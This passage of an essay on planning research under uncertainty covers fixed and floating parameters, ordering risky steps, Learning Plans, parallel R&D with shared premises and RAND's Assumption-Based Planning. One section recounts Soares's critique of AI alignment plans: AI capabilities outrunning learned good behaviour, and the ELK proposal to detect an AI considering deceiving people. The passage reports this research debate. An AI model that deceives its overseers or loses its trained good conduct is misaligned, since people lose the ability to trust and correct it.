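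Fischbach and Walsh deal with this by having researchers decide which parameters of a project are fixed and which can float. A parameter is any feature of the project that could have been different, such as the disease, the organism or the technique. If the kidney lab fixes the compound and lets the bacterium float, and the bacterium dies in the gut, the lab can switch to another species or a drug. If the lab fixes the engineered bacterium and lets the compound float, the same result may end the project, but if the compound turns out to be harmless, the lab can choose another target. The same list of assumptions leads to different decisions depending on what the lab wants to keep.

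The best answer to the charge that writing down assumptions makes research rigid is that people expect to change the ones they have left open. In Burton Klein's fighter projects, a developer who had left the choice of engine open would have expected to change it. In Stanford News' *How to pick* (2024), Fischbach says he has seen no real project without "some serious twists and turns". He thinks people who plan are choosing "an ensemble of paths", so they can usually switch to another when one closes. He gives the example of someone who cares about both artificial intelligence and climate change and decides to combine them. AI may be the wrong tool for the climate problem they wanted to solve, and fixing both parameters at the start makes this harder to notice.

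Something still has to stay fixed, and Fischbach wants researchers to be very honest with themselves about what they are solving for. Letting the technique float does not answer March's objection, because it does not help a group whose purpose has changed. Fischbach leaves some room for a change of purpose. In *Michael Fischbach and the scientific decision tree*, an episode of Yanai and Lercher's podcast Night Science, he advises using a crisis in a project to find out what the project is really about. A group that does this may end up floating a parameter it had fixed, and will then need a new list of assumptions.

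Fischbach wants students to spend months choosing a problem, which is a lot of planning for someone who learns mainly by trying things. He told Stanford News that his students value the slower process, partly because they have seen graduate projects suffer from haste. Their approval is a reason to take the course seriously, but it does not show that they did better research than students who started sooner.

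### Doing the step most likely to fail first

When a project has several risky steps, Fischbach and Walsh's list does not by itself determine which to take first. Steinhardt recommends starting with the step that provides the most information per unit of time. Working from easiest to hardest wastes effort when the hard part fails, but the reverse order is not quite right either, because a step can be hard just because it is long and tedious.

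Suppose a project has two steps and needs both of them to succeed. Step A takes 10 days and fails 10 percent of the time. Step B takes 2 days and fails 60 percent of the time. If the step the researcher does first fails, the researcher stops and never has to do the other one, so the expected costs are:

A first: 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 11.8 days

B first: 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 6 days

The chance that both steps succeed is 36 percent in either order. Starting with B nearly halves the expected time because B usually fails, and the researcher can then drop the project without spending ten days on A.

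The general rule is to start with the step that has the highest chance of failure per day, which is 30 percentage points for B and one for A. Steinhardt worried that comparing orders would become unmanageable for longer projects, since even ten steps can go in more than 3.6 million orders. But the same ratio works for any number of steps. Swapping two neighboring steps changes only the cost of those two, so if f is a step's chance of failure and t is the time it takes, step i should come before step j whenever

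fᵢ / tᵢ > fⱼ / tⱼ

Ranking every step this way gives the lowest expected cost if the steps fail independently and each failure shows up only at the end of its step.

Steinhardt also gives a version for steps that can fail at any moment during the work. If a step has a chance p of succeeding and takes time t, its failure rate is −ln(p)/t, and the step with the highest rate goes first. The rate is about 0.01 a day for A and 0.46 for B, so B still goes first. The two versions can disagree when the steps are closely matched. Steinhardt compares a 30-minute step that succeeds 90 percent of the time with a four-hour step that succeeds 40 percent of the time. The short step goes first under the first version but second under the other. The choice makes little difference here, because under the first version's assumptions the expected times are 246 minutes with the short step first and 252 minutes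 with the long step first.

This tolerance matters because researchers do not know the odds. Steinhardt admits the numbers in his examples are made up, and in practice he sorts steps into rough classes of likelihood. In the example with A and B, B should go first as long as its chance of failure is above 2 percent, so a researcher who guessed 60 percent when the true chance was 5 percent would still choose the right order.

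Steinhardt expects to gain even more by testing whether each step is feasible before doing any of them in full, which he calls de-risking. Someone who needs a large dataset can download and inspect a few thousand examples before building the rest. Someone designing a system with three components can replace the most difficult one with a fake that cheats, for instance by looking at the correct answers. If the system still performs badly, the real component isn't worth building. In mathematics, a counterexample to an intermediate claim can rule out a whole method of proof. Klein used the same reasoning to argue for loose plans in weapons development.

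Steinhardt reports that he made little progress for over a year before he worked this way, and that he then finished a project every four months on average. He acknowledges that other changes contributed, and one person's experience is much weaker evidence than experiments on teams trained to test their assumptions.

Laboratories that had not adopted his rule also provide some evidence. *Exploit or Explore?* examines how labs that work out the three-dimensional structures of molecules divided their resources among projects. The labs considered what they would learn from a trial as well as what it might produce. In simulations where they stopped exploring, they found substantially fewer structures and earned substantially fewer citations. But these labs ran a very large number of similar projects, each of which either produced a structure or didn't, so they had plenty of chances to learn the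 odds. A group attempting something for the first time has no such record. The labs' behavior also suggests that experienced researchers may already give some weight to what a trial would teach them, without a formal method.

### Soares's claim that alignment plans miss the hard part

AI alignment researchers have argued publicly over which assumption their plans should test first. In July 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to align advanced AI, reviewed more than a dozen plans and concluded that most missed the hard part of the problem.

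Soares thinks the hard part is what he calls the sharp left turn. He expects that at some point an AI's abilities will begin to carry over to many new kinds of task, while the good behavior it learned in training will not. He compares this to human evolution, which favored people who left more descendants, but eventually people became clever enough to invent birth control. A month earlier, in *A central AI alignment problem*, he had written that almost nobody was focusing on the technical challenges he considered most central. By his count, at least nine approaches either assumed the key problems away or hoped to avoid them. About three, all supported by MIRI, attacked part of the difficulty, and one or two others might help if they succeeded far beyond his expectations.

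Soares reached this conclusion partly by looking for implicit assumptions, much as RAND's team had done with the Army's documents. One of the plans was Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit. ELK would train a second system to report what an AI knows, including whether it is considering deceiving people. Soares argued that the plan relied on an unstated assumption that an AI gets most of its abilities from slow, step-by-step training, whereas people get many of theirs from culture and textbooks. If an AI also gained abilities outside training, its developers might not be able to correct it quickly enough, and the reporting system might no longer be able to interpret it. He thought at least one other plan relied on the same assumption.

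He wrote both sides of most of the conversations in his essay and warned that he was probably misrepresenting some people's views, and several of those people replied.

Paul Christiano, who led ARC, wrote that ARC already looked at the whole plan and picked the step "most likely to fail". He listed four ways an AI might gain abilities outside ordinary training, such as searching internally for strategies that work or using new algorithms. He wrote that some of these posed real problems but none seemed fatal to the plan. His main complaint was that the sharp left turn was too vague to test a proposal against. He wanted Soares to describe what an AI might be computing when ELK failed.

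Another alignment researcher, John Wentworth, objected that making a vague danger concrete may itself be the hard part. If so, a group that works only on what it can already state clearly may never do that part. Christiano answered that "concrete" did not have to mean "formal", and that anyone who saw a real pattern of failure should be able to point to it in a particular case. Wentworth largely accepted this.

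Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind agreed that the plans he favored did not deal much with the sharp left turn. He had left it out deliberately because he thought it was unlikely and was trying to solve the problem in the situations he expected. Richard Ngo, another of the researchers Soares criticized, gave Soares's view a probability of perhaps 20 percent and wanted more people to work on the possibility that alignment is hard.

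Others said that Soares had misread them. He had criticized a proposal to train AI systems to be truthful, but the relevant appendix's main author replied that it did not offer such training as a solution to the central problems. According to the appendix, work on truthfulness would probably run into many of the same difficulties. Stuart Armstrong complained that Soares had mistaken a minor feature of Armstrong's method, having an AI ask people about ambiguous cases, for the main idea. Armstrong's group was trying to get an AI to generate several possible extensions of its learned goal and then choose a safe one.

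The exchange is good evidence that an outsider can find assumptions worth discussing. Shah stated which possibility he was setting aside, and Christiano explained in detail how his plan might cope if abilities came from somewhere other than training. The exchange is weaker evidence that ordering work by risk would help people agree. Soares and Christiano both wanted to work on the hardest part first but disagreed about which part that was, and the AI systems that might have settled the disagreement did not exist.

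The disagreement continued for years after the exchange. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay from November 2025, argued that little evidence had yet ruled out a very hard version of the problem. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded the next month, Shah said he expected people to see problems coming. He also thought researchers could already make progress on underlying challenges such as overseeing systems more capable than people.

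### Unlisted steps and convenient tests

Steinhardt's rule still works fairly well when the odds are wrong, but it can fail badly when a step is missing. Suppose the project with steps A and B also depends on a premise C, which has a 50 percent chance of being false and takes one day to test. A researcher who lists C will test it first and can expect to spend 4 days on the whole project. A researcher who overlooks C will complete both A and B 36 percent of the time, and half of those projects will still fail because C was false from the start. The calculation for A and B would not reveal the omission.

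So the rule cannot replace the slower work of finding implicit assumptions. In research, the list of assumptions may also change faster than anyone can work through it. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* describes a problem it calls capacity allocation as extremely hard-looking and crucial to ARC's later attempts to explain how AI models behave. About a year later, according to a comment on the essay, ARC's plan had become much more concrete and no longer seemed to need a solution to that problem. A team that had started with the step most likely to fail might have spent that year on a problem its plan was about to drop.

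The savings also depend on the earlier work being useless if a later step fails. Starting with B saves 5.8 days on average, almost entirely because B fails 60 percent of the time, and the researcher would otherwise have already spent ten days on A. If A produces something valuable on its own, such as the worm data that Yanai and Lercher's group collected, much of that time is not wasted. Floating parameters make this more likely, since a group that can replace a failed step may still need the others. Steinhardt could seldom do this in his own projects, because when the hard part failed, he usually had to rethink the whole structure and lost the easy parts too.

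The rule has another problem when a test takes a long time. Instead of C, suppose the project depends on a premise D that has a 90 percent chance of being false and takes 1,000 days to test. D's chance of failure per day is tiny, so the rule puts it last. This is correct for someone determined to continue until a step fails, because the expected time is about 366 days, compared with about 1,001 if D goes first. But 36 percent of the time, the group will have two successes to report after 12 days, and it may appear to be well on its way even though the project still has only a 10 percent chance of working. If the money or the group's interest runs out then, nobody will ever test D. The rule only orders the tests, so the group also has to ask whether the project is worth starting.

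Researchers already have reasons to prefer convenient tests. Fischbach warns his students against choosing a problem because it is easy. In *[Link] Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, a forum discussion of Steinhardt's essay, one reader remarks that even smart people often avoid a certain part of a project without realizing it. Soares thought many newcomers to alignment were studying features of current AI systems that had little to do with the difficulties he expected later. If he is right about the sharp left turn, these newcomers could follow Steinhardt's rule carefully and still never test the premise that matters most.

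Fischbach and Walsh's list is more useful here than a ranking because it shows that D is a high-risk assumption that won't be tested for nearly three years. Colleagues can then ask whether a cheaper test would answer part of the question, or whether the group should choose a different project.

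## The case for choosing the method by the kind of uncertainty

A third position, held mostly by people who study innovation and project management, is that a team should plan in detail where it can say what might go wrong and use looser methods where it can't. On this view, a lab that plans to engineer a gut bacterium should plan in detail, because it can name its doubtful assumptions in the first week and schedule a test for each. Yanai and Lercher's group needed a looser method, because it was looking for something else when it collected the worm data and could not have listed the assumptions behind its main finding.

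### Planning one round at a time

*Implementing a Learning Plan to Counter Project Uncertainty* (Rice, O'Connor and Pierantozzi, 2008) ranks five planning methods by how much uncertainty they suit, from least to most.

| Method | Where it fits |
|---|---|
| Operating plan | Routine work with predictable results |
| Stage-Gate, in which managers decide after each stage whether to continue | Fairly predictable development, where the main doubt is technical |
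| Milestone planning | Somewhat more uncertain projects with a clear end point |
| Discovery-driven planning | More uncertain projects, still with a clear end point |
| Learning Plan | Breakthrough projects with several kinds of uncertainty at once |

Rice and colleagues define a breakthrough as a product with features new to the world, at least five times the known performance, or costs at least 30 percent lower. They think breakthrough projects seldom have the clear end point that discovery-driven planning needs. BioBarrier's planners could work back from a profit figure because they already knew what they would be selling. If a company has invented an unusual material but doesn't know who might want it, it has no price or sales volume to work back from.

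Rice and colleagues' method for this situation is the Learning Plan. A team writes down what it knows and does not know, rates how critical each gap is, and makes an assumption about each one. It then compares several ways of testing each assumption and picks the one from which it expects to learn the most for the time and money. Before running the test, the team and the people who will judge its progress agree on what result would prove or disprove the assumption. Afterwards, the team works out how the result affects its other assumptions and the whole project, and an oversight board decides whether to fund another round, or "learning loop."

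The team does this under four headings. Technical uncertainty covers the underlying science and whether anyone can manufacture the product reliably. Market uncertainty covers what customers want and how to reach them. Organizational uncertainty covers doubts about the company itself, such as whether the project would survive if the executive who protects it left. Resource uncertainty covers money, people and skills. Rice and colleagues warn that technical staff tend to test technical assumptions and neglect the others, any of which can end a project. A project team at Eaton, an industrial manufacturer, realized after its first loop that the firm it had taken for a customer was a potential competitor. For a research group, the closest equivalent of market uncertainty is whether anyone would use the result.

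According to Rice and colleagues, teams usually need three or four loops before the path toward a particular application is clear enough for discovery-driven planning. Rice and colleagues are therefore postponing the more structured method rather than rejecting it. A company wants a product, so its loops should eventually lead to an application. An open-ended research program may finish its fourth loop with a better question and have to start again, and it could repeat this for years.

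The Learning Plan is itself an assumption-surfacing method, but its users plan only as far as the next round of tests. They revise their list of assumptions after every round, which largely answers the objection that such a list becomes useless when the goal changes. The method is less helpful to March's playful researcher, who cannot yet say what a test should show.

Rice and colleagues based the Learning Plan on a seven-year study of 12 projects in 10 large companies, including DuPont, General Motors and IBM. They interviewed the teams as the work went on, which made it harder for people to tidy up the story afterwards. The idea came from a participant who, when asked how he measured progress, replied "learning per dollar spent". The study is good evidence about the problems such teams face. For example, outside money determined whether nine of the 12 projects continued or were cancelled.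 But because the researchers derived the Learning Plan from these projects, the projects cannot also count as a test of it.

The evidence from companies that later used the plan is thinner. A program manager said it let his company decide in six months whether to continue one project, when the decision would previously have taken two years. Air Products, a maker of industrial gases and chemicals, said the plan cut the time by 50 percent. Pierantozzi used to be its director of business development, and there was no comparison group. A faster decision is an improvement only if it is the right one, and Rice and colleagues themselves worry that inexperienced boards will stop projects too soon.

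### Instructions, learning and parallel trials

The ranking treats uncertainty mainly as a matter of degree. In *On Uncertainty, Ambiguity, and Complexity in Project Management*, Pich, Loch and De Meyer (2002) wanted to explain why some experts tell managers to plan for contingencies while others tell them to experiment or to try several solutions at once. They argue that each piece of advice suits a team with a different gap in its knowledge.

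They describe a project with a short formula. Let ω be the state of the world at the start, A the actions the team takes, and M the causal process that turns the two into a final state. The value of the project is then

Π(M(ω, A), A)

where Π is a payoff function that depends on the final state and on the actions themselves. A team that knew ω and M, and could do the calculation, would simply choose the best A. Real teams have a list of events they think could matter and a rough causal model of their own. Pich and colleagues define exactly when these are good enough. The list is adequate if two states of the world that the team treats as the same event always give the same payoff, whatever the team does. The causal model is adequate if what really happens always falls within what the team expected from its actions.

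When both are adequate, the team can use what Pich and colleagues call instructionism, which means deciding in advance what to do and how to respond to each signal that may arrive. Their example is Ladera Ranch, a construction project in Southern California whose team moved millions of cubic yards of earth. The team did not know how wet the soil would be at each spot, but it knew that wet soil needs more digging and takes longer to settle. In principle it could have written a plan for every case, but there were too many combinations, so it met weekly and adjusted the plan using the same understanding of the job.

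Sometimes the diggers found prehistoric ruins or a rare species. The plan didn't cover such finds, so the team had to revise its understanding of the project before it could plan again. Pich and colleagues call this "learning". A team that expects to need it should keep an overall vision but plan only the next few tasks in detail. Its managers should judge it partly on how well it solves problems, because its original targets may become obsolete.

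Their third response, selectionism, is to run several attempts and keep the best. With m attempts, each following its own policy and ending with payoff Πᵢ, the team gets

max(Π₁, Π₂, …, Πₘ)

Running several attempts in parallel suits projects in which so many factors interact that nobody can work out beforehand which attempt is best, or in which learning would take too long. NASA developed the lunar module this way in the 1960s. Teams can share results and drop an attempt once it clearly cannot match another.

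Pich and colleagues checked whether three responses were enough by comparing them with how living things cope with an uncertain future. Some reptiles' eggs develop as male or female depending on temperature, which is a prepared response to a signal. Immune systems remember new infections, and some species produce many varied offspring, of which a few survive. The comparison gives some reason to think the list is complete, but it does not show which response a laboratory should use. They offer only rough advice on that choice, writing that "precise rules of when to use which approach are currently unknown". If parallel attempts are expensive and there is no hurry, a team might follow one path and revise it, but it might try several if learning is slow and the result is urgent.

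In this scheme, the later steps of ABP are mostly instructionism, because they prepare only for failures that planners have thought of. The search for implicit assumptions is different because it can uncover factors they have overlooked. Loch, Solt and Bailey (2006), in *Diagnosing Unforeseeable Uncertainty in a New Venture*, point out that a team treats any overlooked factor as if it had a fixed value, which may be the wrong one. In ABP's terms, the team is making an implicit assumption. When RAND's team found eight implicit assumptions in the Army's documents, the Army could plan for some things it could not have planned for before. So it makes sense to look for implicit assumptions even in a project full of unforeseeable uncertainty, as long as nobody expects to find them all.

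Loch and colleagues give an example of how much a careful search can miss. In the late 1990s, an American and a German company built a plant in Trinidad, called Circored, to make iron from ore by a radically new process. They managed the known risks carefully, but the process had worked only in laboratory tests. At full scale, dust circulated where it shouldn't have and material stuck to the pipe walls. Stabilizing the plant took two years of trial and error.

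### What startups did and how they fared

Sommer, Loch and Dong (2009), in *Managing Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty in Startup Companies*, studied 58 new companies in Shanghai, which offer some evidence on whether matching the method to the uncertainty helps. They define unforeseeable uncertainty as "the inability to recognize and articulate all relevant variables affecting performance". A company that doesn't know what share of hospitals will buy its wash still knows that the share matters, whereas a company facing unforeseeable uncertainty is unaware of at least one variable that matters.

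They found that ordinary risk planning was enough for startups with little unforeseeable uncertainty and little complexity. When unforeseeable uncertainty was high, trial-and-error learning, in which a firm repeatedly changes its goals and its course of action, had the highest potential. When complexity was high too, parallel trials were preferable, provided the firm could wait to choose among them until it saw how each performed in the market.

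The theory behind the study explains why learning does worse in the last case. A firm that improves one product by small changes may reach a point where no small change helps, even though a very different product would have been much better. Parallel trials reduce that risk by starting from several different products. But they help little if the firm has to pick a winner before the factors it overlooked can show up.

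A group studying AI systems that nobody has built would struggle to meet that condition. It could test five ways of supervising a future system in parallel on today's systems, but it would have to choose among them by how well they work today, and might discard the one that would have worked best later.

The firms in the study chose their own methods, and better managers may have chosen better methods and also succeeded for other reasons. According to the 2006 draft by Loch and colleagues, which gives the sample as 65 firms, each firm filled in a ten-page questionnaire and had a two-hour interview. The researchers also measured uncertainty, methods and success after the event, and managers who had changed course several times might well remember their market as less predictable than it had seemed at the start. Randomized trials with startups, which other researchers have run, can better separate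 the effect of a method from the effect of the kind of manager who picks it.

Companies do not seem to match methods to uncertainty reliably on their own. Loch, Sommer and two others later surveyed 100 telecom startups in Israel, and 51 replied. INSEAD Knowledge's *What to do when everything changes* reports that only 40 percent of the firms with little risk or complexity did formal, detailed planning, though it would have helped them. Firms facing high uncertainty tended to plan too much and then stick to their plans, even when they described themselves as flexible. Sommer thought that such a startup needs some idea of its direction, but that detailed planning "beyond the next milestone is pretty futile". The survey also found that firms ran too few parallel trials, especially of technology.

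### Locating what a team does not know

Choosing a method this way seems to require a team to know how much it has overlooked. Loch and colleagues accept that nobody can list unknown factors in advance, but they think a team can often tell roughly where those factors lie. They suggest dividing a venture into parts that affect one another as little as possible, then asking, for each part, how much experience the team has, how many of the known factors are new to it, and how many tests anyone has run.

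They tried this at Escend Technologies, a Silicon Valley company that made software to help electronics manufacturers work with their outside sales representatives. By mid-2003, Escend had spent $16 million of its investors' money and was losing $650,000 a month. Elaine Bailey, a partner at one of the investors, took over as interim chief executive and had three weeks to recommend whether to invest more.

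Bailey divided the company's situation into ten areas. Most of the problems, including the rate of spending and an inactive sales team, were serious but familiar, and the support team turned out to be a strength. She did not know whether customers needed the product or whether the industry was ready to share information through common software. The product's missing functions were a possible third gap in her knowledge. She managed the familiar problems in the usual way and investigated the gaps with no fixed idea of what she would learn. She talked to customers, analysts, academics and investors who had turned Escend down, and she and her team redrew their account of the market on a whiteboard every day. After the three weeks she decided that there was a market, and Escend raised another $7 million.

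Bailey is one of the paper's three authors, and her own firm supplied part of the money, so the case is weak evidence that she was right about the market. But it does show that someone can quickly separate the parts of a project that need a plan from the parts that need an open search. The same division could help a research group. For example, a team testing whether an AI system reports its reasoning honestly may know exactly how to collect the transcripts and run the statistics, but have very little idea whether its measure of honesty means anything. The team could plan the data collection to the week and investigate the measure without a fixed plan.

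Dividing a project into parts can also miss hidden premises. A team rates each part by how unfamiliar it feels, but a hidden premise may be in a part that feels familiar. The biologists who dismissed CRISPR's spacers would probably not have rated them as highly uncertain.

### Parallel research and shared premises

Running several approaches at once seems to avoid this difficulty. If one rests on a false premise, another may not, and nobody has to know in advance which one does. RAND economists made the case for this strategy in weapons development. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) found parallel projects most clearly worthwhile when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, did not know which design was best, and could build prototypes for a small part of the total cost.

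Richard Nelson developed the argument in a 1961 paper with a numerical example, which Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, goes through. The Air Force wants a new fighter. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months, and testing it reveals whether the design is a good one or a poor one. A good design, which has a 40 percent chance, needs another $50 million and 20 months. A poor one needs another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force finishes a good design if it has one and otherwise makes do with a poor one. With one prototype the expected cost is

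10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100 = $90 million

With two, the chance that both are poor falls to 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the expected cost is

20 + 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 100 = $88 million

The same calculation gives the rest of the table.

| Prototypes built at once | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90.0 million | 58.0 months |
| 2 | $88.0 million | 50.8 months |
| 3 | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
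| 4 | $96.5 million | 43.9 months |
| 5 | $103.9 million | 42.3 months |

The second prototype saves more money than it costs, and it also saves seven months. If each month of delay costs the Air Force $1 million, three prototypes are best. Nelson concluded that people should be slow to call competing projects wasteful.

Scherer, an economist who had worked on the same problem in the 1960s, objects that Nelson left out the option of building prototypes in sequence. The Air Force could build up to three, stopping as soon as one is good. This costs $80.4 million on average, less than in any row of the table, but takes 65.7 months. Building three at once is better only if a month's delay costs more than about $540,000. Scherer notes that small university projects usually proceed one attempt at a time, while important problems tend to attract several groups at once.

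Both calculations depend on the prototypes being independent, so that one poor design does not make the next more likely to be poor. If all the designs instead relied on the same new alloy and were good or poor together, the second prototype would add $10 million to the cost and save no time.

Scherer stated this assumption openly in an earlier paper, *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects* (1966). If each of N approaches fails with probability q, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one works is

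1 − q^N

Five approaches with a 20 percent chance each therefore have a 67 percent chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67).

Now suppose that all five need the same hidden premise, which has a 50 percent chance of being true. If it is true, each approach works 40 percent of the time, independently of the others, and if it is false, none of them works. Each approach still has a 20 percent chance overall (0.5 × 0.4), so anyone who assessed them separately would notice no difference. But the chance that at least one works is now only

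0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁵) = 0.46

Adding more approaches of the same kind hardly helps, because the total can never exceed the 50 percent chance that the premise is true.

| Number of approaches | Chance of at least one success if independent | Chance if all share the premise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 32% |
| 5 | 67% | 46% |
| 10 | 89% | 50% |

A funder who discovered the premise could replace one of the five approaches with one that does not need it. If the replacement also had a 20 percent chance, the total would rise from 46 to 55 percent, which is a bigger gain than adding five more approaches that need the premise. Any replacement with more than about a 5 percent chance would be a better fifth choice, even though it would look like the worst proposal when judged on its own.

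If the premise is cheap to test, the funder can also save money by testing it first. Suppose each of the five approaches costs $1 million. Half the time, the premise will turn out to be false and the funder will spend nothing on them, which saves $2.5 million on average, less the cost of the test. The chance of success stays at 46 percent, but the funder can spend the savings on something that does not depend on the premise.

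Even a funder who only suspected that the premise existed would get some warning by running the approaches in turn. After one failure, the chance that the premise is false rises from 50 to 62.5 percent (0.5 / 0.8). After four, it is about 89 percent, and the fifth approach has less than a 5 percent chance of working. If the approaches were independent, the fifth would still have a 20 percent chance after four failures. Groups working in parallel get no such warning until they have all spent their money.

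Shared premises are probably common in research, partly because of how scientists compete. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, criticized earlier economists for assuming that the risks of different research strategies are independent. Much scientific knowledge is public, so researchers attack the same problems with similar ideas and often make the same discovery separately. Dasgupta and Maskin argue that competition makes rivals' projects more alike than they should be, because most of the credit goes to whoever succeeds first. A lab that copies its rival's approach may win that credit, even though society gains almost nothing from a second success. Trying something different helps society most when the rival fails, but a lab that pays extra to do so gets no additional reward for spreading the risk.

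Their model simplifies science to two competing teams and a prize that goes entirely to the winner. It also covers only similarity that the teams can see. Labs may choose different methods in good faith and still share a premise that none of them has noticed, and then paying them to be different would not be enough.

Approaches can also be negatively correlated, meaning that if one fails, another is more likely to succeed. Dasgupta and Maskin note that basic research sometimes has only one right way to proceed, and nobody knows which it is. If exactly one of five approaches is right and all are equally likely, each has a 20 percent chance, but a program that tries all five is certain to include the right one. A research program gets the most from parallel work when its groups bet on opposite answers to the same uncertain question, so it has to identify that question before assigning the work.

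The wartime atomic bomb project hedged against more than one kind of failure. As Scherer recounts, the United States at first supported five ways of producing the material for a bomb and carried four of them into production. In 1942, each was expected to cost about $100 million. The ranking of the five changed several times. Separation by centrifuge was among the favorites in December 1941, but the government canceled the centrifuge production plant less than a year later. More ways of producing the material would not have helped if nobody could build a working bomb from it. The project also pursued two bomb designs, one for uranium and one for plutonium, which protected it against that failure.

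RAND tried other planning methods for research five years after it published ABP. *New Methods for Robust Science and Technology Planning* (Lempert and Bonomo, 1998) describes a trial for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military. Experts discussed a research plan in a guided online exercise called HyperForum. They also used Exploratory Modeling, a way to compare possible decisions by computer across many futures without first predicting which one will happen. The plan became a portfolio of technology investments, hedged against a wide range of plausible futures.

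Lempert and Bonomo call the trial a successful proof of concept, which is a reason to think the methods are workable, though it takes much longer to learn whether a portfolio chosen this way produces better research. Comparing many futures also avoids one of ABP's shortcuts, because a computer can examine combinations of failures that RAND's planners had to set aside. But the computer can vary only the factors someone has put into the model, so a premise the whole panel takes for granted will be true in every future it examines.

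## Do goals have to be fixed before assumptions can be found?

ABP, as its designers described it, does not require fixed goals. Dewar and colleagues thought the method became more useful as an organization became less certain of its goals, and they suggested that planners with clear goals might manage with something simpler. However, they required planners to have already made hard choices about what to do, even if they were unsure of the goal, and many research plans would not meet that condition.

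### Why ABP's designers recommended it for unclear goals

Dewar and colleagues chart plans on two axes. One is the planner's level in the organization, from a single unit up to the executive. The other runs from short-range planning, where only the means are in doubt, to long-range planning, where the ends are too. They expected ABP to help most when executives plan far ahead. Planners lower down receive specific directions and mostly have to decide how to carry them out.

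They thought that easier methods, such as extrapolating trends, may be just as sound in the near term, so planners need ABP only for the period beyond which they no longer trust those methods. The further ahead planners look, the more assumptions are likely to fail, and the more they will find to do today. Plans for an uncertain future also contain more assumptions to begin with because, as Dewar later explained, planners have to make more guesses before they can make progress.

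The case for using Assumption-Based Planning (ABP) depends on how uncertain the goals are, rather than how far ahead the plan looks. During the Cold War, Army planners could be fairly sure that the Soviet Union would remain the main threat for another 10 to 20 years, so their goals usually became unclear only when they looked 25 years or more ahead. After the Soviet collapse, the Army began to consider ABP for mid-range and even short-range plans. By the same reasoning, the method should suit a research program that may change its goals next year.

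In the Army 21 exercise, the search for assumptions even led planners to a new goal. At a three-day workshop, participants imagined a world in which the United Nations used regional armies for its land operations and the US Army had lost its primary role in maintaining global stability, with only a minor role left overseas. They redesigned the Army around domestic work such as border policing, handling civil disorder, and training and education, but kept a combat force of three to five divisions for use abroad. They then decided they preferred this world to the existing one and listed actions the Army could take immediately to help bring it about.

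A workshop can prefer a new mission without the Army adopting it, so this is weak evidence about whether the method changes what organizations do. But it is good evidence that people can use ABP without treating their goal as settled. A research group's goals change mostly because of its own results. The group could list premises about those results, such as "honesty is a single property", and imagine that they are false, though this would not prepare it for a result nobody had imagined.

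Dewar and colleagues also deliberately excluded from ABP the plan for a world in which every assumption holds. In that world the ends stay the same, and planners mostly have schedules and equipment left to work out. Dewar and colleagues feared that so much detail would discourage people from considering other ends. ABP instead produces a short list of actions to take now and signposts to watch, and planners leave later decisions until their ends are clearer. This is close to the advice that someone worried about rigid research plans might give.

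### The Army's wish list

Dewar and colleagues ran into the method's limits when they tried it on the Army Modernization Memorandum, a strategy for modernizing the Army's equipment. Early on, the people preparing the memorandum ranked every modernization step that seemed relevant, regardless of cost. The list was a plan in the sense that the Army would have wanted to do everything on it if its budget had been unlimited.

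The results were disappointing because the assumptions that RAND's team could identify were very general, and the list covered just about anything that might happen. The team could conclude only that the people who drew up the list had done an important part of their job well. Someone might have disputed the ranking, but with unlimited money the Army would have bought everything, so the order would not have mattered.

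Later, the Army fitted the list to a budget, and the agencies overseeing it made their own changes. The new version took a much narrower view of what would be important in the future, and Dewar and colleagues judged it ready for ABP. They report no findings from applying the method to it. The case is therefore good evidence that ABP can fail on a list without a budget, but weaker evidence that adding a budget is enough to make ABP work.

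An example shows why a budget should help. Suppose an AI safety group has two ideas for detecting when a model is lying. One is to examine the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. The other is to ask the model many related questions and compare the answers. Each idea needs five researchers for two years. The group values the first at 10 points if researchers can still examine the internal activity of the most advanced models after those two years, and at 0 if they can't. It values the second at 6 points either way.

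If the group could have as many researchers as it liked for free, it would pursue both ideas whatever it expected about access. The premise "we will still have access" would not be load-bearing, because negating it would not change the plan. But if the group has only five researchers to spare, the premise is load-bearing, because the group should choose the first idea if access will continue and the second if it won't.

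The choice also reveals what the group believes. If p is the probability that access will continue, the first idea is worth 10p on average, so it is the better choice only if

10p > 6, or p > 0.6

A group that picks the first idea is acting as if access is more than 60 percent likely to continue, even if nobody has mentioned access. An outsider can find this assumption by asking what the group gave up and when that would have been the better choice.

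This inference is only as reliable as the group's reasons for choosing. The group may have picked the first idea because somebody already knew the technique. Dewar and colleagues warn that people rarely apply one coherent set of criteria when they make trade-offs, so even a plan with a budget can contain a jumble of assumptions, some of which may conflict. They thought sorting out this jumble was part of ABP's value.

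### Plans that are both distant and complete

The two pieces of advice are hard to follow together because ABP should be most useful for distant, uncertain plans, which tend to be the least complete. Dewar and colleagues admit that "there is clearly a tension here". They answer that a plan does not need much detail but must be close to implementation. By that point, planners have accepted the resource limits at their level. For example, an army's leaders can decide how many tank divisions to keep without planning crew training.

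Planners can have a distant goal and still make firm near-term commitments. The draft doctrine in Army 21 looked about 15 years ahead. Dewar and colleagues concede that using it was "somewhat premature", although its writers had paused their work. By the time the 1993 report appeared, the Army had renamed the concept and was revising it again. A research plan doesn't have to be final either, as long as it doesn't change while people examine it.

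Later planners built on this combination. Walker, Haasnoot and Kwakkel reviewed adaptive planning methods that all have their roots in ABP. The guiding principles they describe include committing to short-term actions while keeping options open, and connecting short-term targets to long-term goals. Both would suit an open-ended research program. The methods' key computational tool is a fast, simple model that planners run many times to find the situations in which a plan fails. This tool is harder to transfer because researchers can seldom build such a model of their own project, since they would need to know much of what they are trying to find out.

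### Testing a research goal and a research commitment

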